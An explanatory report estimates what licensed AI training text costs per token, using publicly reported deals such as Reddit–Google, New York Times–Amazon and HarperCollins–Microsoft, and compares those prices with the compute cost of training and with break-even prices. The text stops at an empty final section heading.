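# What Licensed AI Training Data Costs per Token, Estimated from Disclosed Deals

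## How a deal's value becomes a price per token

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by running trillions of words of text through them and adjusting them until they predict the words well. Developers copied most of that text for free from public web pages, but since 2023 AI companies have also paid news publishers, academic publishers and online platforms for some of it. The contracts often include a training licence, which is permission from whoever controls a body of text (a corpus) to train models on it. A few of the sums are public, and dividing one by the amount of text it covers gives an implied price.

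We can use a price per token to compare a newspaper archive with a forum's posts, however different the contracts. We can also compare it with the cost of the computing needed to train on the same text. It is also relevant to a dispute about what AI companies owe writers. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) note that a corpus can be valued by its market price, the labour that went into it or the benefits it will bring. They chose labour and estimated the replacement cost, which is what it would cost to pay people to write an equal amount of text from scratch. An implied price is instead based on what a buyer agreed to pay, which may be far from what the writing cost and from what the text adds to a model.

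Publishers do not sell text by the token, the small unit in which models process it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) distinguishes several ways of pricing data. Under per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, song or minute of video. Under aggregate licensing, which dominates the large deals, the buyer pays a fixed fee for time-limited access to a whole corpus or feed. Other buyers pay for labelling work on existing data or commission new material. Only per-unit pricing ties the payment to a quantity, so for most text deals a price per token has to be calculated by dividing the payment by the number of tokens.

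### From words to tokens

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The calculation is then:

> implied price = payment attributable to training ÷ tokens covered
>
> tokens covered ≈ words covered ÷ 0.75

If a company pays $1 million to train on a billion words, or about 1.33 billion tokens, the implied price is $750 per million tokens.

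Converting words to tokens is approximate. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, so a million words could be 1.25 to 1.67 million tokens. The count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which developers sometimes change. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says the model's updated tokenizer can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. For the same deal, that would make the estimated price per token up to 26% lower. These errors are small compared with the ones that follow.

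### The payment

A deal's reported total can be uncertain and may include more than cash. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its news titles to OpenAI. The companies would not discuss the contract's length or value, according to an Associated Press report, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*. The widely cited figure comes from the *Journal*, which wrote that the deal "could be worth" more than $250 million over five years. The Japan Times (2024) pointed out that this sum includes credits for the use of OpenAI's technology as well as cash. A credit costs OpenAI only the computing needed to honour it, and saves News Corp only what it would otherwise have spent. OpenAI may also have a marketing motive for offering credits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that they lock publishers in, since switching supplier becomes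 expensive once their products run on OpenAI's models. The split between cash and credits has not been published, so anyone estimating a price per token has to guess it.

News Corp's later contract with Meta is worth "up to" $50 million a year for three years, according to a *Journal* figure cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). No minimum has been published. Deals are commonly reported as maximums because fees often vary with use. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who tracks AI deals, reports in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* that most contracts combine a fixed payment with a variable one. OpenAI pays Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, a one-off sum for training and a larger fee under an annual licence. If the annual licence covers no training, dividing the whole sum by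 the size of the archive gives more than double the true training price. The British publisher Reach has a purely usage-based contract with Amazon, listed in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), so there is no total to divide until Amazon has used the text.

A longer contract also raises a deal's total value without making the archive any bigger. Media and the Machine gives terms from two years (the Associated Press and OpenAI) to six (the image library Shutterstock and OpenAI). Renewals raise the same difficulty. When OpenAI and the magazine publisher Future (2026) renewed their partnership in December 2026, it is unclear whether OpenAI was paying again for the same back issues or only for new articles and the right to show them. Prices can also change after a deal is signed. The Associated Press, for example, reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms if another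 publisher gets better ones.

Most licences are also non-exclusive, so the seller can sell the same text to other buyers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark OpenAI's contract with News Corp as exclusive and say that it earned a premium for exclusivity, which is hard to reconcile with the later sale to Meta. Text sold non-exclusively has two valid prices per token: what one buyer pays, and what the seller earns from all its buyers together. The price one buyer pays is the relevant one for comparison with a developer's computing costs.

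### What else the buyer pays for

OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announces access to current and archived articles and permission to display News Corp's content in answers to users' questions, but does not mention training. The Associated Press report adds that OpenAI will also use the articles for training. MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) describes a contract with the broadcaster that likewise covers its archive, new output, training and user searches. The agreement in AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) instead lets Microsoft's assistant show snippets and summaries from Australian newspapers, and a payment of that kind probably does not belong in a calculation of the price per token.

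Showing current articles to users depends on retrieval, which means the system fetches a document when someone asks a question instead of relying on what the model learned in training. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag (2025) explains that developers might buy a licence for retrieval even if they are free to train on the same text, because answers built on retrieved articles tend to quote or closely paraphrase them, which may infringe copyright.

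Sag's other example is Reddit, which has sold its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts. Its users grant it a broad but non-exclusive licence, and a non-exclusive licensee cannot sue for infringement. Sag therefore concludes that Google and OpenAI were paying mainly for access. An official feed is more reliable than a scraper (a program that copies web pages), which can break when a site is redesigned. The official feed also removes the risk that Reddit sues for breach of its terms of service. Sag interprets the Axel Springer and News Corp deals similarly, as fees for access to paywalled content and for delivering summaries.

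Where the seller does own the copyright, part of the payment may be for avoiding or settling a lawsuit. In the United States, the legal question is whether training counts as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Publishers who have sued sometimes end up selling. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for example, settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Developments in court also affect this part of the price. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that material unsealed in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. Anthropic long relied on fair use while its rivals paid. It first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

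Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, doubt that fear of lawsuits explains everything. A fair-use defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the work, and courts increasingly count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists. Every licence that an AI company signs is evidence of that market, and so weakens its own defence in the cases it is still fighting, where much more money is at stake. Why sign, then? Their answer is that a large firm can afford a world in which everyone must pay for training text, and a start-up cannot. They call this anticompetitive acquiescence: accepting a cost because it falls harder on rivals. They concede that the intent is difficult to prove, since settling an uncertain question can be sensible in its own right. (Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some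 of the pending cases.)

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent hurts a start-up only if somebody sues it. A copyright case over training costs about the same to bring against a four-engineer start-up as against a giant, and the start-up would go bankrupt before paying. So far, almost all the defendants have been rich companies. Jing acknowledges that this could change if rights holders form collective bodies that make enforcement cheap. If Lemley and Noti-Victor are right, part of the payment is not for the text, and the implied price overstates what the text was worth to the buyer. Jing's evidence suggests that this part is small for now, but nobody has measured it.

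The share of a deal's value that pays for training also seems to be shrinking. Kelly had logged 99 deals by September 2026, when he discussed them in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and he estimates that roughly 40 to 50% now emphasise it. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the fall may be smaller than these figures suggest. But the direction fits his earlier count in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), where deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Dividing whole payments by tokens will therefore overstate the training price more for recent deals than for old ones, and could make the change in what deals include look like a rise in price.

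### The text

Sellers name the publications they license but don't say how many words those contain. OpenAI's announcement of its News Corp deal lists fifteen publications "and others" and says that the company's remaining businesses are outside the deal. These exclusions are large, and include the book publisher HarperCollins and Factiva, a database that draws on some 30,000 sources. Outsiders can't get the word count from the buyer either, because most developers disclose only the size of their training data and not its contents, as Kandpal and Raffel observe. They therefore have to estimate how many articles a publisher has produced, how long the articles are, and how many years they cover.

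The years of text to count depend on what the buyer wanted. The academic publisher Wiley made a one-time sale of books it had already published, so the price per token is the sale price divided by the tokens in those books. For a news feed, it is the yearly fee divided by the tokens in that year's articles. News contracts tend to cover both an archive and new articles, and a long archive can hold many times a year's output.

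A deal can also include text that the buyer did not need. Newspapers with the same owner share stories, and many newspapers print the same agency copy. Developers usually remove these duplicates before training. The buyer may also have scraped the open part of the archive years earlier, so that only the paywalled part is new. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out more generally that a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. Two companies could therefore pay the same fee for the same archive but very different prices per new token.

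The result is an average price per token, whichever token count is used. Davies reports that an executive at People Inc., the American magazine publisher, has described its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under such terms, Meta pays nothing extra for one more article or for a second pass through the same corpus during training.

### One contract, two prices

An invented example shows how much the choices can affect the result. A newspaper group signs a five-year contract with an AI company for an announced "up to $50 million". That total consists of $30 million in cash, $10 million in credits and $10 million in bonuses that depend on use. The contract covers training, display and retrieval. The archive holds 3 billion words and the group publishes another 150 million a year, so the buyer gets 3.75 billion words over the term. The buyer had already scraped 60%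 of those words from open pages, and a fifth of the rest are duplicates.

| | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment counted | A third of the cash: $10 million | All cash and credits: $40 million |
| Words counted | All text supplied: 3.75 billion | New, distinct text: 1.2 billion |
| Tokens (words ÷ 0.75) | 5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Implied price per million tokens | $2,000 | $25,000 |

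Both columns are defensible. The cautious estimator assigns a third of the cash to each of the three uses and ignores credits because they are not money. The generous one assumes that the buyer could not have had the training rights without signing the whole package, and that it paid for text it lacked. Their results differ more than twelvefold, with a factor of four coming from the payment and about three from the text. Someone who thought the buyer cared only about fresh news would divide $8 million a year in cash and credits by 200 million new tokens and get a still higher price, $40,000 per million tokens.

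### How little the parties disclose

Most of these inputs are missing for real contracts. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals for text, images and other media in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They found no published revenue for 57 of them. The other 16 total $677.3 million, counting the low end of any range. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table of 24 deals gives a reported value for most of them, but no word or token count for any text corpus. Sometimes the payment is public only as part of a larger figure. People Inc., for example, told investors that Meta and Apple News were significant contributors to $52.7 million of quarterly "licensing and other" revenue, but did not give separate figures for them.

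Public deals may also be a small and unrepresentative sample. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private contracts for every public one. If that guess is right, the 91 deals on Kelly's list at the time would imply about 4,500 to 9,100 private contracts. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), the publisher Scott Purcell calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception that the rest of the industry misreads as a baseline. The contracts that reach the press are probably bigger than most, but it is less clear that they also cost more per token, since a seller like News Corp has far more text to deliver.

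## The prices that disclosed deals imply

A quoted rate is the easiest price to work out because it doesn't require estimating how much text a deal covered. Daniela Braga, chief executive of the data broker Defined.ai, put the market rate for text at $0.001 per word in Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (April 2024). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so the price is about $750 per million tokens.

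Braga's customers include Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, so she should know what large buyers pay, though a broker also has an interest in the number she gives a reporter. Her rate is now more than two years old, and it doesn't distinguish between types of text, such as chat logs and textbooks. The owner of the text gets less than the full $750 per million tokens, because Defined.ai splits its earnings with its suppliers. One supplier of photos, podcasts and medical data said he passes on 20 to 30% of a deal to the owners. If writers got the same share, they would receive $150 to $225 per million tokens.

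### Books

HarperCollins, News Corp's book publisher, charges $5,000 per book for three years of use in AI training under a deal that became public in November 2024. The author and publisher split the fee equally. HarperCollins confirmed to Publishers Weekly only that an unnamed company would use "select nonfiction backlist titles". Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft.

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of training data, published a breakdown of the fee in *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data*. It took an average adult book to be 275 pages and 75,000 words, and arrived at $1,667 per title, $6 per page and $0.022 per word for each year. In tokens, the calculation is:

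> 75,000 words ÷ 0.75 = 100,000 tokens
>
> $5,000 ÷ 0.1 million tokens = $50,000 per million tokens, or about $16,700 for each year

The assumed length is reasonable. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a training dataset that includes 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. They average about 71,000 words, or 107,000 tokens. The three-year total is probably a better guide than the yearly figure, because training on a book still affects the model after the term ends. Robert Gottlieb, a literary agent, told Publishers Weekly that nobody knows what the end of the term means for a model that can't be untrained.

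Because the fee is flat, the price per token depends heavily on a book's length. A 500-page biography with the same number of words per page would cost $27,500 per million tokens. The author Daniel Kibblesmith received an offer for a picture book, and a 500-word picture book would cost $7.5 million per million tokens. Microsoft has some control over the price per token because it can choose its titles. It accepted limits that a buyer of bulk text might not, including a cap on how much of a book its system may reproduce (200 consecutive words or 5% of the text) and a promise not to take books from pirate sites.

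Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors gives a similar figure, but it isn't a licence price. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which PPC Land (2026) calls the largest publicly reported sum for a copyright claim in the industry. That is about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, or $30,000 per million tokens at the same average length. The payment was for downloading the books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement ended the claims over that past copying and gave Anthropic no permission to train on the books in future. The sum also didn't depend on the length of the books, because US law sets damages per work, from $750 up to $150,000 for wilful infringement.

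The same ruling allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If buying and scanning a 100,000-token book costs $20, the text costs $200 per million tokens, far less than HarperCollins charges. But Microsoft's deal became public seven months before that ruling, when Microsoft could not be sure that this cheaper method was legal.

### Reddit

Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. The usual estimate of how much data it gets comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Dolma, an open corpus for training language models. In Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data*, published in May 2024, he put Reddit at 3.4% of Dolma. That share matches version 1.7 of the corpus, in which Reddit supplies 79.9 billion of 2,308.5 billion tokens, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* (2023). The previous version has 89 billion Reddit tokens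 out of 3,059 billion, or 2.9%. Both versions contain about 377 million Reddit documents, so much of the difference probably comes from the tokenizers.

| Reddit tokens assumed | Price per million tokens, for one year of access |
|---|---|
| 79.9 billion (Dolma 1.7) | $750 |
| 89 billion (Dolma 1.6) | $670 |
| 100 billion (a round figure) | $600 |

Reddit told investors that its data contracts run for two to three years, according to Quartz. If Google's contract does too, Google will pay $1,500 to $2,250 per million tokens over the full term. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that OpenAI pays an estimated $70 million a year for similar access. At that rate, Reddit earns about $1,600 a year per million tokens from the two buyers together.

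These prices could be too high because Dolma's Reddit text is English only, stops in March 2023 and has been filtered several times, so Google gets more text and pays less per token. They could also be too low, because anyone could download most of those posts before Reddit closed off free access, and Google may be paying mainly for new ones. Lambert points out that Reddit's users will need years to write as much again, and that the amount of new text at the time of signing was "quite low". If a year of new posts came to a tenth of Dolma's Reddit text, Google would be paying about $7,500 per million new tokens.

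### Lambert's case against the deals

Lambert used the Reddit figures to argue that licensed text is a bad purchase. He was writing in response to reports that leading developers were running out of data. He thought the shortage would hurt open-source developers, while companies such as OpenAI and Google could generate training text with their existing models.

He first calculated that if ChatGPT answered ten million queries a day with 1,000 tokens each, OpenAI would gain 10 billion candidate training tokens daily. He expected larger computing clusters to raise this to a trillion. He then priced a trillion tokens of synthetic text, which is training text written by a language model. At OpenAI's public price for GPT-4o, with the 50% discount for jobs that can wait, they would cost $7.5 million. He guessed that OpenAI's own cost would be at least $5 million. That is $5 to $7.50 per million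 tokens, and he concluded that generating text was "likely 10 to 100 times cheaper than buying data".

Lambert didn't show how he got that ratio, but it's about right for Reddit. At $750 per million tokens, a year of Reddit costs 100 to 150 times as much as his synthetic text. For HarperCollins's books, the ratio is 6,700 to 10,000, so his range is far too low for the expensive deals.

Lambert argued that companies paid so much because they could afford to, and that the deals looked like a legal strategy to push lawsuits onto firms with less money. He estimated that $60 million a year would pay for a cluster of 2,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a sum that smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral would struggle to find. Lemley and Noti-Victor later made a similar argument about rivals' costs, and Jing's objection applies to both.

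The cost comparison only works if generated and licensed tokens are equally useful, and Lambert conceded that cheap generation "doesn't solve the quality issue". A developer that discards nine of every ten generated tokens pays $50 to $75 per million for those it keeps, which is still much less than $750. But filtering can't add facts that the model never had, and Lambert acknowledged that licensed text might be valuable for current events and for learning to hold long conversations.

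Lambert also predicted that Reddit's bargaining position would weaken as people moved to chatbots. So far it seems to have strengthened. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Reddit was the domain that Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited most between August 2024 and June 2025. Reddit has since sought a contract under which it would earn more as its posts become more important to AI answers. But this reflects demand for retrieval, so Lambert could still be right about the text's value for training.

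Developers can also get human text cheaply by asking their own users for it. In 2026 Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its model Muse Spark 1.3, but charged customers who let it train on their data only $0.10 and $0.20. Tunguz, in *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, calculates from this discount that Meta is paying $1.24 per million tokens for the data. This is a price for very mixed text, since much of what people send to a model is probably pasted documents and code, some of it sent repeatedly.

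### The New York Times

Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. Besides training, the deal lets Amazon show summaries and excerpts in products such as its Alexa voice assistant, and it includes the paper's cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). The companies haven't disclosed how the fee is split among these uses, so the prices below are calculated as if all of it paid for the text.

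We can estimate the size of the *Times* archive from a database that the journalist Ted Alcorn built for *Below the Fold*, using the paper's own archive service to collect every article since January 2000. The database contains 2.2 million articles and 1.5 billion words, according to kottke.org's *Who Merits the Longest NY Times Obituaries?* That is about 2 billion tokens. The count doesn't exactly match the text that Amazon licensed, because it leaves out The Athletic, records many interactive articles as having no words, and includes stories from news agencies, which the *Times* may have no right to license.

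Amazon pays $10,000 to $12,500 per million tokens in that archive for each year of access. But if Amazon mainly wants new articles, the payment should be divided by a year's output instead. The database averages 60 million words a year, or 80 million tokens, which raises the price to between $250,000 and $310,000 per million. With a lower estimate of the paper's output, 47 million tokens a year, the price is $425,000 to $530,000.

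The price per token is much lower if the contract covers everything the paper has ever printed. The New York Times' *New York Times Article Archive* puts the complete run since 1851 at over 13 million articles. If older articles are as long as recent ones, about 680 words, the archive contains nearly 12 billion tokens and the implied price is $1,700 to $2,100 per million. But Amazon may have had little reason to pay for the older articles, because the paper stores those from before 1981 as page images and the oldest are out of copyright.

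Some of the text was also available for free. *The Data Wall Is Here* cites the *Times*'s complaint against OpenAI, according to which a filtered 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, contained over 100 million tokens from nytimes.com. That is only about 5% of the newspaper's archive since 2000, but Common Crawl has published many other snapshots.

### Deals without a word count

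OpenAI's contract with News Corp is the largest, and although we can't calculate its implied price, we can estimate how much text it would buy at the rates in other deals. It is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year. At the rate Amazon pays for the *Times* archive from 2000 onward, that would buy 4 to 5 billion tokens, or two to two and a half such archives, which is plausible for a group with more than fifteen titles. At Reddit's rate, it would buy 67 billion tokens, or more than thirty *Times* archives, which is much less plausible. News Corp's titles therefore probably cost OpenAI more per token than Reddit costs Google. Meta's later contract, at up to $50 million a year, would have a similar price per token if it covers the same text.

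Prices are harder to estimate for academic publishers because the disclosed figures don't include the number of books. Quartz lists two sales by Wiley, for $23 million and $21 million, and an initial $10 million payment from Microsoft to Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis. Wiley's $23 million sale would cover 4,600 books at HarperCollins's $5,000 per title, or about 307,000 books of average length at Defined.ai's rate per word.

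### Text sold each time a model reads it

A few sellers now do charge by the token, but for retrieval. Bigdata.com, a data service owned by the analytics company RavenPack, introduced such prices on July 20, 2026, as it announced in *Why AI bills keep climbing (and what actually brings it down)* (2026). Benitez, in *Understanding token-based usage*, lists four price bands per million tokens retrieved:

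- $8 to $10 for web pages, company data and regulatory filings
- $22 to $25 for curated datasets, such as measures of sentiment
- $36 to $74 for text such as transcripts of earnings calls
- $86 to $98 for the scarcest material, such as interviews with experts

About $8 of each price pays for the computing needed to find and deliver the text, so the licence itself costs at most $90.

That is far less than $50,000 for a book, but the customer pays again each time a model retrieves the passage. A publisher that received the whole $90 would need customers to retrieve every token about 560 times to earn what HarperCollins gets for three years of training, or about eight times to match a year of Google's payments to Reddit. Use would be uneven, though. Benitez describes a system that takes from a 20,000-token document only the 200 tokens that answer a question, so popular passages could earn a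 lot while most of an archive earns nothing.

Heavy users can avoid the charge per token. Bigdata.com offers them a flat subscription to a set of content, after which they pay only for search and delivery (*Pricing built for how agents consume data*). The fee for the content is then fixed, as in the large training deals.

### Why the prices are so far apart

The table lists the cases in order of price. The Reddit and *Times* figures cover one year of access, and the HarperCollins figure covers three.

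| Deal or rate | Payment | Tokens counted | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's discount for permission to train | 92% off the standard price | Customers' own data | $1.24 |
| Synthetic text, Lambert's 2024 estimate | $5–7.5 million | 1 trillion | $5–7.50 |
| Bigdata.com, per retrieval | Price list | Passages retrieved | $8–98 |
| Defined.ai | $0.001 per word | 1.33 per word | $750 |
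| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | 79.9 billion | $750 |
| *Times* and Amazon, archive since 1851 | $20–25 million a year | About 12 billion | $1,700–2,100 |
| *Times* and Amazon, archive since 2000 | $20–25 million a year | 2 billion | $10,000–12,500 |
| Anthropic settlement (damages, not a licence) | $3,000 per book | 100,000 per book | $30,000 |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per book | 100,000 per book | $50,000 |
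| *Times* and Amazon, one year's output | $20–25 million a year | 80 million | $250,000–310,000 |

The price per token depends most on which text we count. Our choice of articles changes the *Times* contract's price per token by a factor of about 150, while HarperCollins's books cost only 67 times as much per token as Reddit's posts. Any ranking of publishers by price per token is therefore unreliable unless we count the same kind of text for each, either the whole archive or only new work.

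The amount of text matters almost as much, because fees vary much less than archive sizes do. In Quartz's list, annual payments for news and forum text range from $5–10 million for the *Financial Times* to $60 million for Reddit. Google pays Reddit about three times what Amazon pays the *Times*, but for forty times as many tokens as the *Times* has published since 2000. Buyers seem to decide what a relationship with a seller is worth, so the price per token depends on how much text the seller has. High per-token prices occur only where the quantity is small. At HarperCollins's rate, for example, the Reddit text in Dolma would cost $4 billion.

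Image prices show the same pattern. Freepik, a stock-image company, told Reuters that it licensed most of its archive of 200 million images at 2 to 4 cents each. Braga's rate was $1 to $2 per image, 25 to 100 times as much. A bulk discount is the obvious explanation, though some of the gap may reflect quality or exclusivity.

The type of text also affects the price. Bigdata.com's price list is the best evidence of how much, because one seller set all the prices and counts tokens the same way. Its expert interviews cost about ten times as much as its web pages. If the ratio is similar for training data, quality and scarcity could explain a good part of the price gap between forum posts and selected nonfiction, but not all of it.

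The rest probably comes from bargaining power. Reddit has blocked most automated crawlers and sued Anthropic for scraping, so a developer that wants its new posts has few alternatives to paying. HarperCollins's authors can each refuse, and Gottlieb said that most of his clients were uneasy with the terms. Individuals selling their own data have no such leverage. Vana, a start-up that pools personal data for sale, told the news site Axios that its contributors typically receive a few dollars. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the people who created the material. Reddit's users, for instance, get nothing from the Google contract, so Reddit can accept a price too low to persuade many of them to write a post.

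Even the *Times*, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, has not obtained a price close to its costs. According to PPC Land, its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said the newspaper spends nearly $2 billion a year to produce about half a million articles, photographs and videos. Amazon's licensing fee covers about 1% of that.

In most markets, competition would narrow gaps as wide as these. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give two reasons why it hasn't for data. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and by then may already have a copy. The buyer also can't tell from examining it whether the seller has the right to sell it. Buyers and sellers therefore negotiate each contract privately, and a seller who has never seen another publisher's terms has little idea what to ask for.

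## The price of data beside the cost of compute, per token

Even free text costs money to train on, because a developer has to run every token through the model on chips it rents or owns. The compute cost per token depends on how many arithmetic operations the model performs for each token and how many operations a dollar buys.

### What one pass costs

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the next token and four to work out the adjustment. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still uses this rule to relate model size, tokens and computing budget. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, counts only these active parameters.

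> operations per token ≈ 6 × active parameters
>
> compute cost per token = operations per token ÷ operations per dollar

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume they run at 40% of that speed. We also assume each chip rents for $2 an hour.

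> 6 × 100 billion × 1 million tokens = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations
>
> 10¹⁵ × 40% × 3,600 seconds ÷ $2 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar
>
> 6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 7.2 × 10¹⁷ = $0.83 per million tokens

At Defined.ai's rate of $750, a licence costs 900 times as much as the compute for one pass through the text, and at HarperCollins's $50,000 it costs 60,000 times as much.

The assumed 40% is realistic. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But $2 an hour is now too low. In mid-October, actual rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and advertised ones $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the median advertised price in November at $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. Large developers negotiate their contracts, so $2.74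 is probably the best guide, and it raises the cost in the example to $1.14.

Some current models are cheaper to train because they have fewer active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. At $2.74 an hour, the formula gives a compute cost of $0.56 per million tokens, or about $18 million for all 33 trillion training tokens. A licence at $750 per million tokens costs about 1,300 times as much as one training pass over the same tokens.

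### Checking the formula

DeepSeek published both the token count and the cost of an earlier model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100. At an assumed $2 an hour, this cost $5.328 million, or $0.36 per million tokens. The formula gives 2.28 million hours and $0.31, which is 14% too low. Both calculations assume the same rent, so the comparison tests only the estimate of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check and predicted 2.5 million hours for the full training, against DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its predicted cost was about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computing.

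The formula does much worse for Trinity Large, a 2026 model from the American start-up Arcee AI. Only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active, and Interconnects reports that it trained on 17 trillion tokens. The Decoder reports that training took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which is 1.6 million chip-hours. At Sarı's reserved price of $5.02 an hour for a B300, that is about $8 million, or $0.48 per million tokens. The formula gives $0.15 per million tokens, using H100s at $2.74 an hour.

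The likely reason is that mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently. In experiments with small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that increasing the number of experts (blocks of parameters that each handle some of the tokens) from one to 32 cut average utilisation from 35.7% to 22.0%. The formula's estimate can therefore be several times too low for models like Trinity Large, but that error is small compared with a factor of 900.

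Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tokens it trains on, but we can still estimate how high its compute cost per token might be. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training. At $2.74 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million. If a model used that much compute on only 33 trillion tokens, the cost would be $5.80 per million tokens, and a licence at $750 per million would still be about 130 times as expensive.

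### The break-even price

So far the comparison is unfair to licensed text, because a developer can use the text many times after paying for it. It may make several passes through the text while training one model, and then train other models on it. DeepSeek, for example, built a single corpus for V4-Pro and a smaller model, V4-Flash. The licence costs as much as the computing when:

> break-even price = compute cost per token × passes × models trained

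If a developer trains six models on the data, with four passes each, the break-even price is $0.83 × 4 × 6 = $20 per million tokens. A licence at $750 per million tokens would break even only after about 900 passes, such as four passes in each of 225 models of this size.

Accounting for the length of the licence widens the gap between the price of Reddit's data and the break-even price, while accounting for experiments narrows it. Three years of Reddit's data would cost Google $2,250 per million tokens, more than 110 times the break-even price of $20. But DeepSeek left experiments out of its reported cost, and they can be a large expense. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, more than twenty times the cost of a single run of 10²⁶ operations. If experiments made the computing spent on the licensed text ten times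 as large, the break-even price would rise to $200, and three years of Reddit's data would still cost 11 times that. Tenfold is probably an overestimate, because many experiments use small models or don't involve the licensed text.

A licence priced above break-even can still be worth buying if the text improves the model more than extra computing would. Kandpal and Raffel suggested studying how to divide a budget between data and computing, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) has since proposed a method. It starts from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of distinct text and the total amount of training. The developer then divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on new text reduces the error as much as the last dollar spent on a bigger model or more training.

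Their worked example holds the budget fixed and raises the price of data:

| Type of data | Price, as a multiple of the price of one operation | Best number of passes | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Web text | 10¹⁰ | 2.7 | 12% |
| Licensed corpora | 10¹² | 80 | 63% |
| Expert-made or simulated | 10¹³ | 1,250 | 86% |

Bryant and Liu chose some of the constants for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little. But at the 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar assumed above, their licensed text costs $1.39 per million tokens and their expert data $14, both far below the price of real licences. A developer that had to buy all its text at $750 would therefore have good reason to buy little, repeat it often and train a smaller model. In practice, developers have plenty of free text and buy licensed text to add to it.

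### What the text would cost to write

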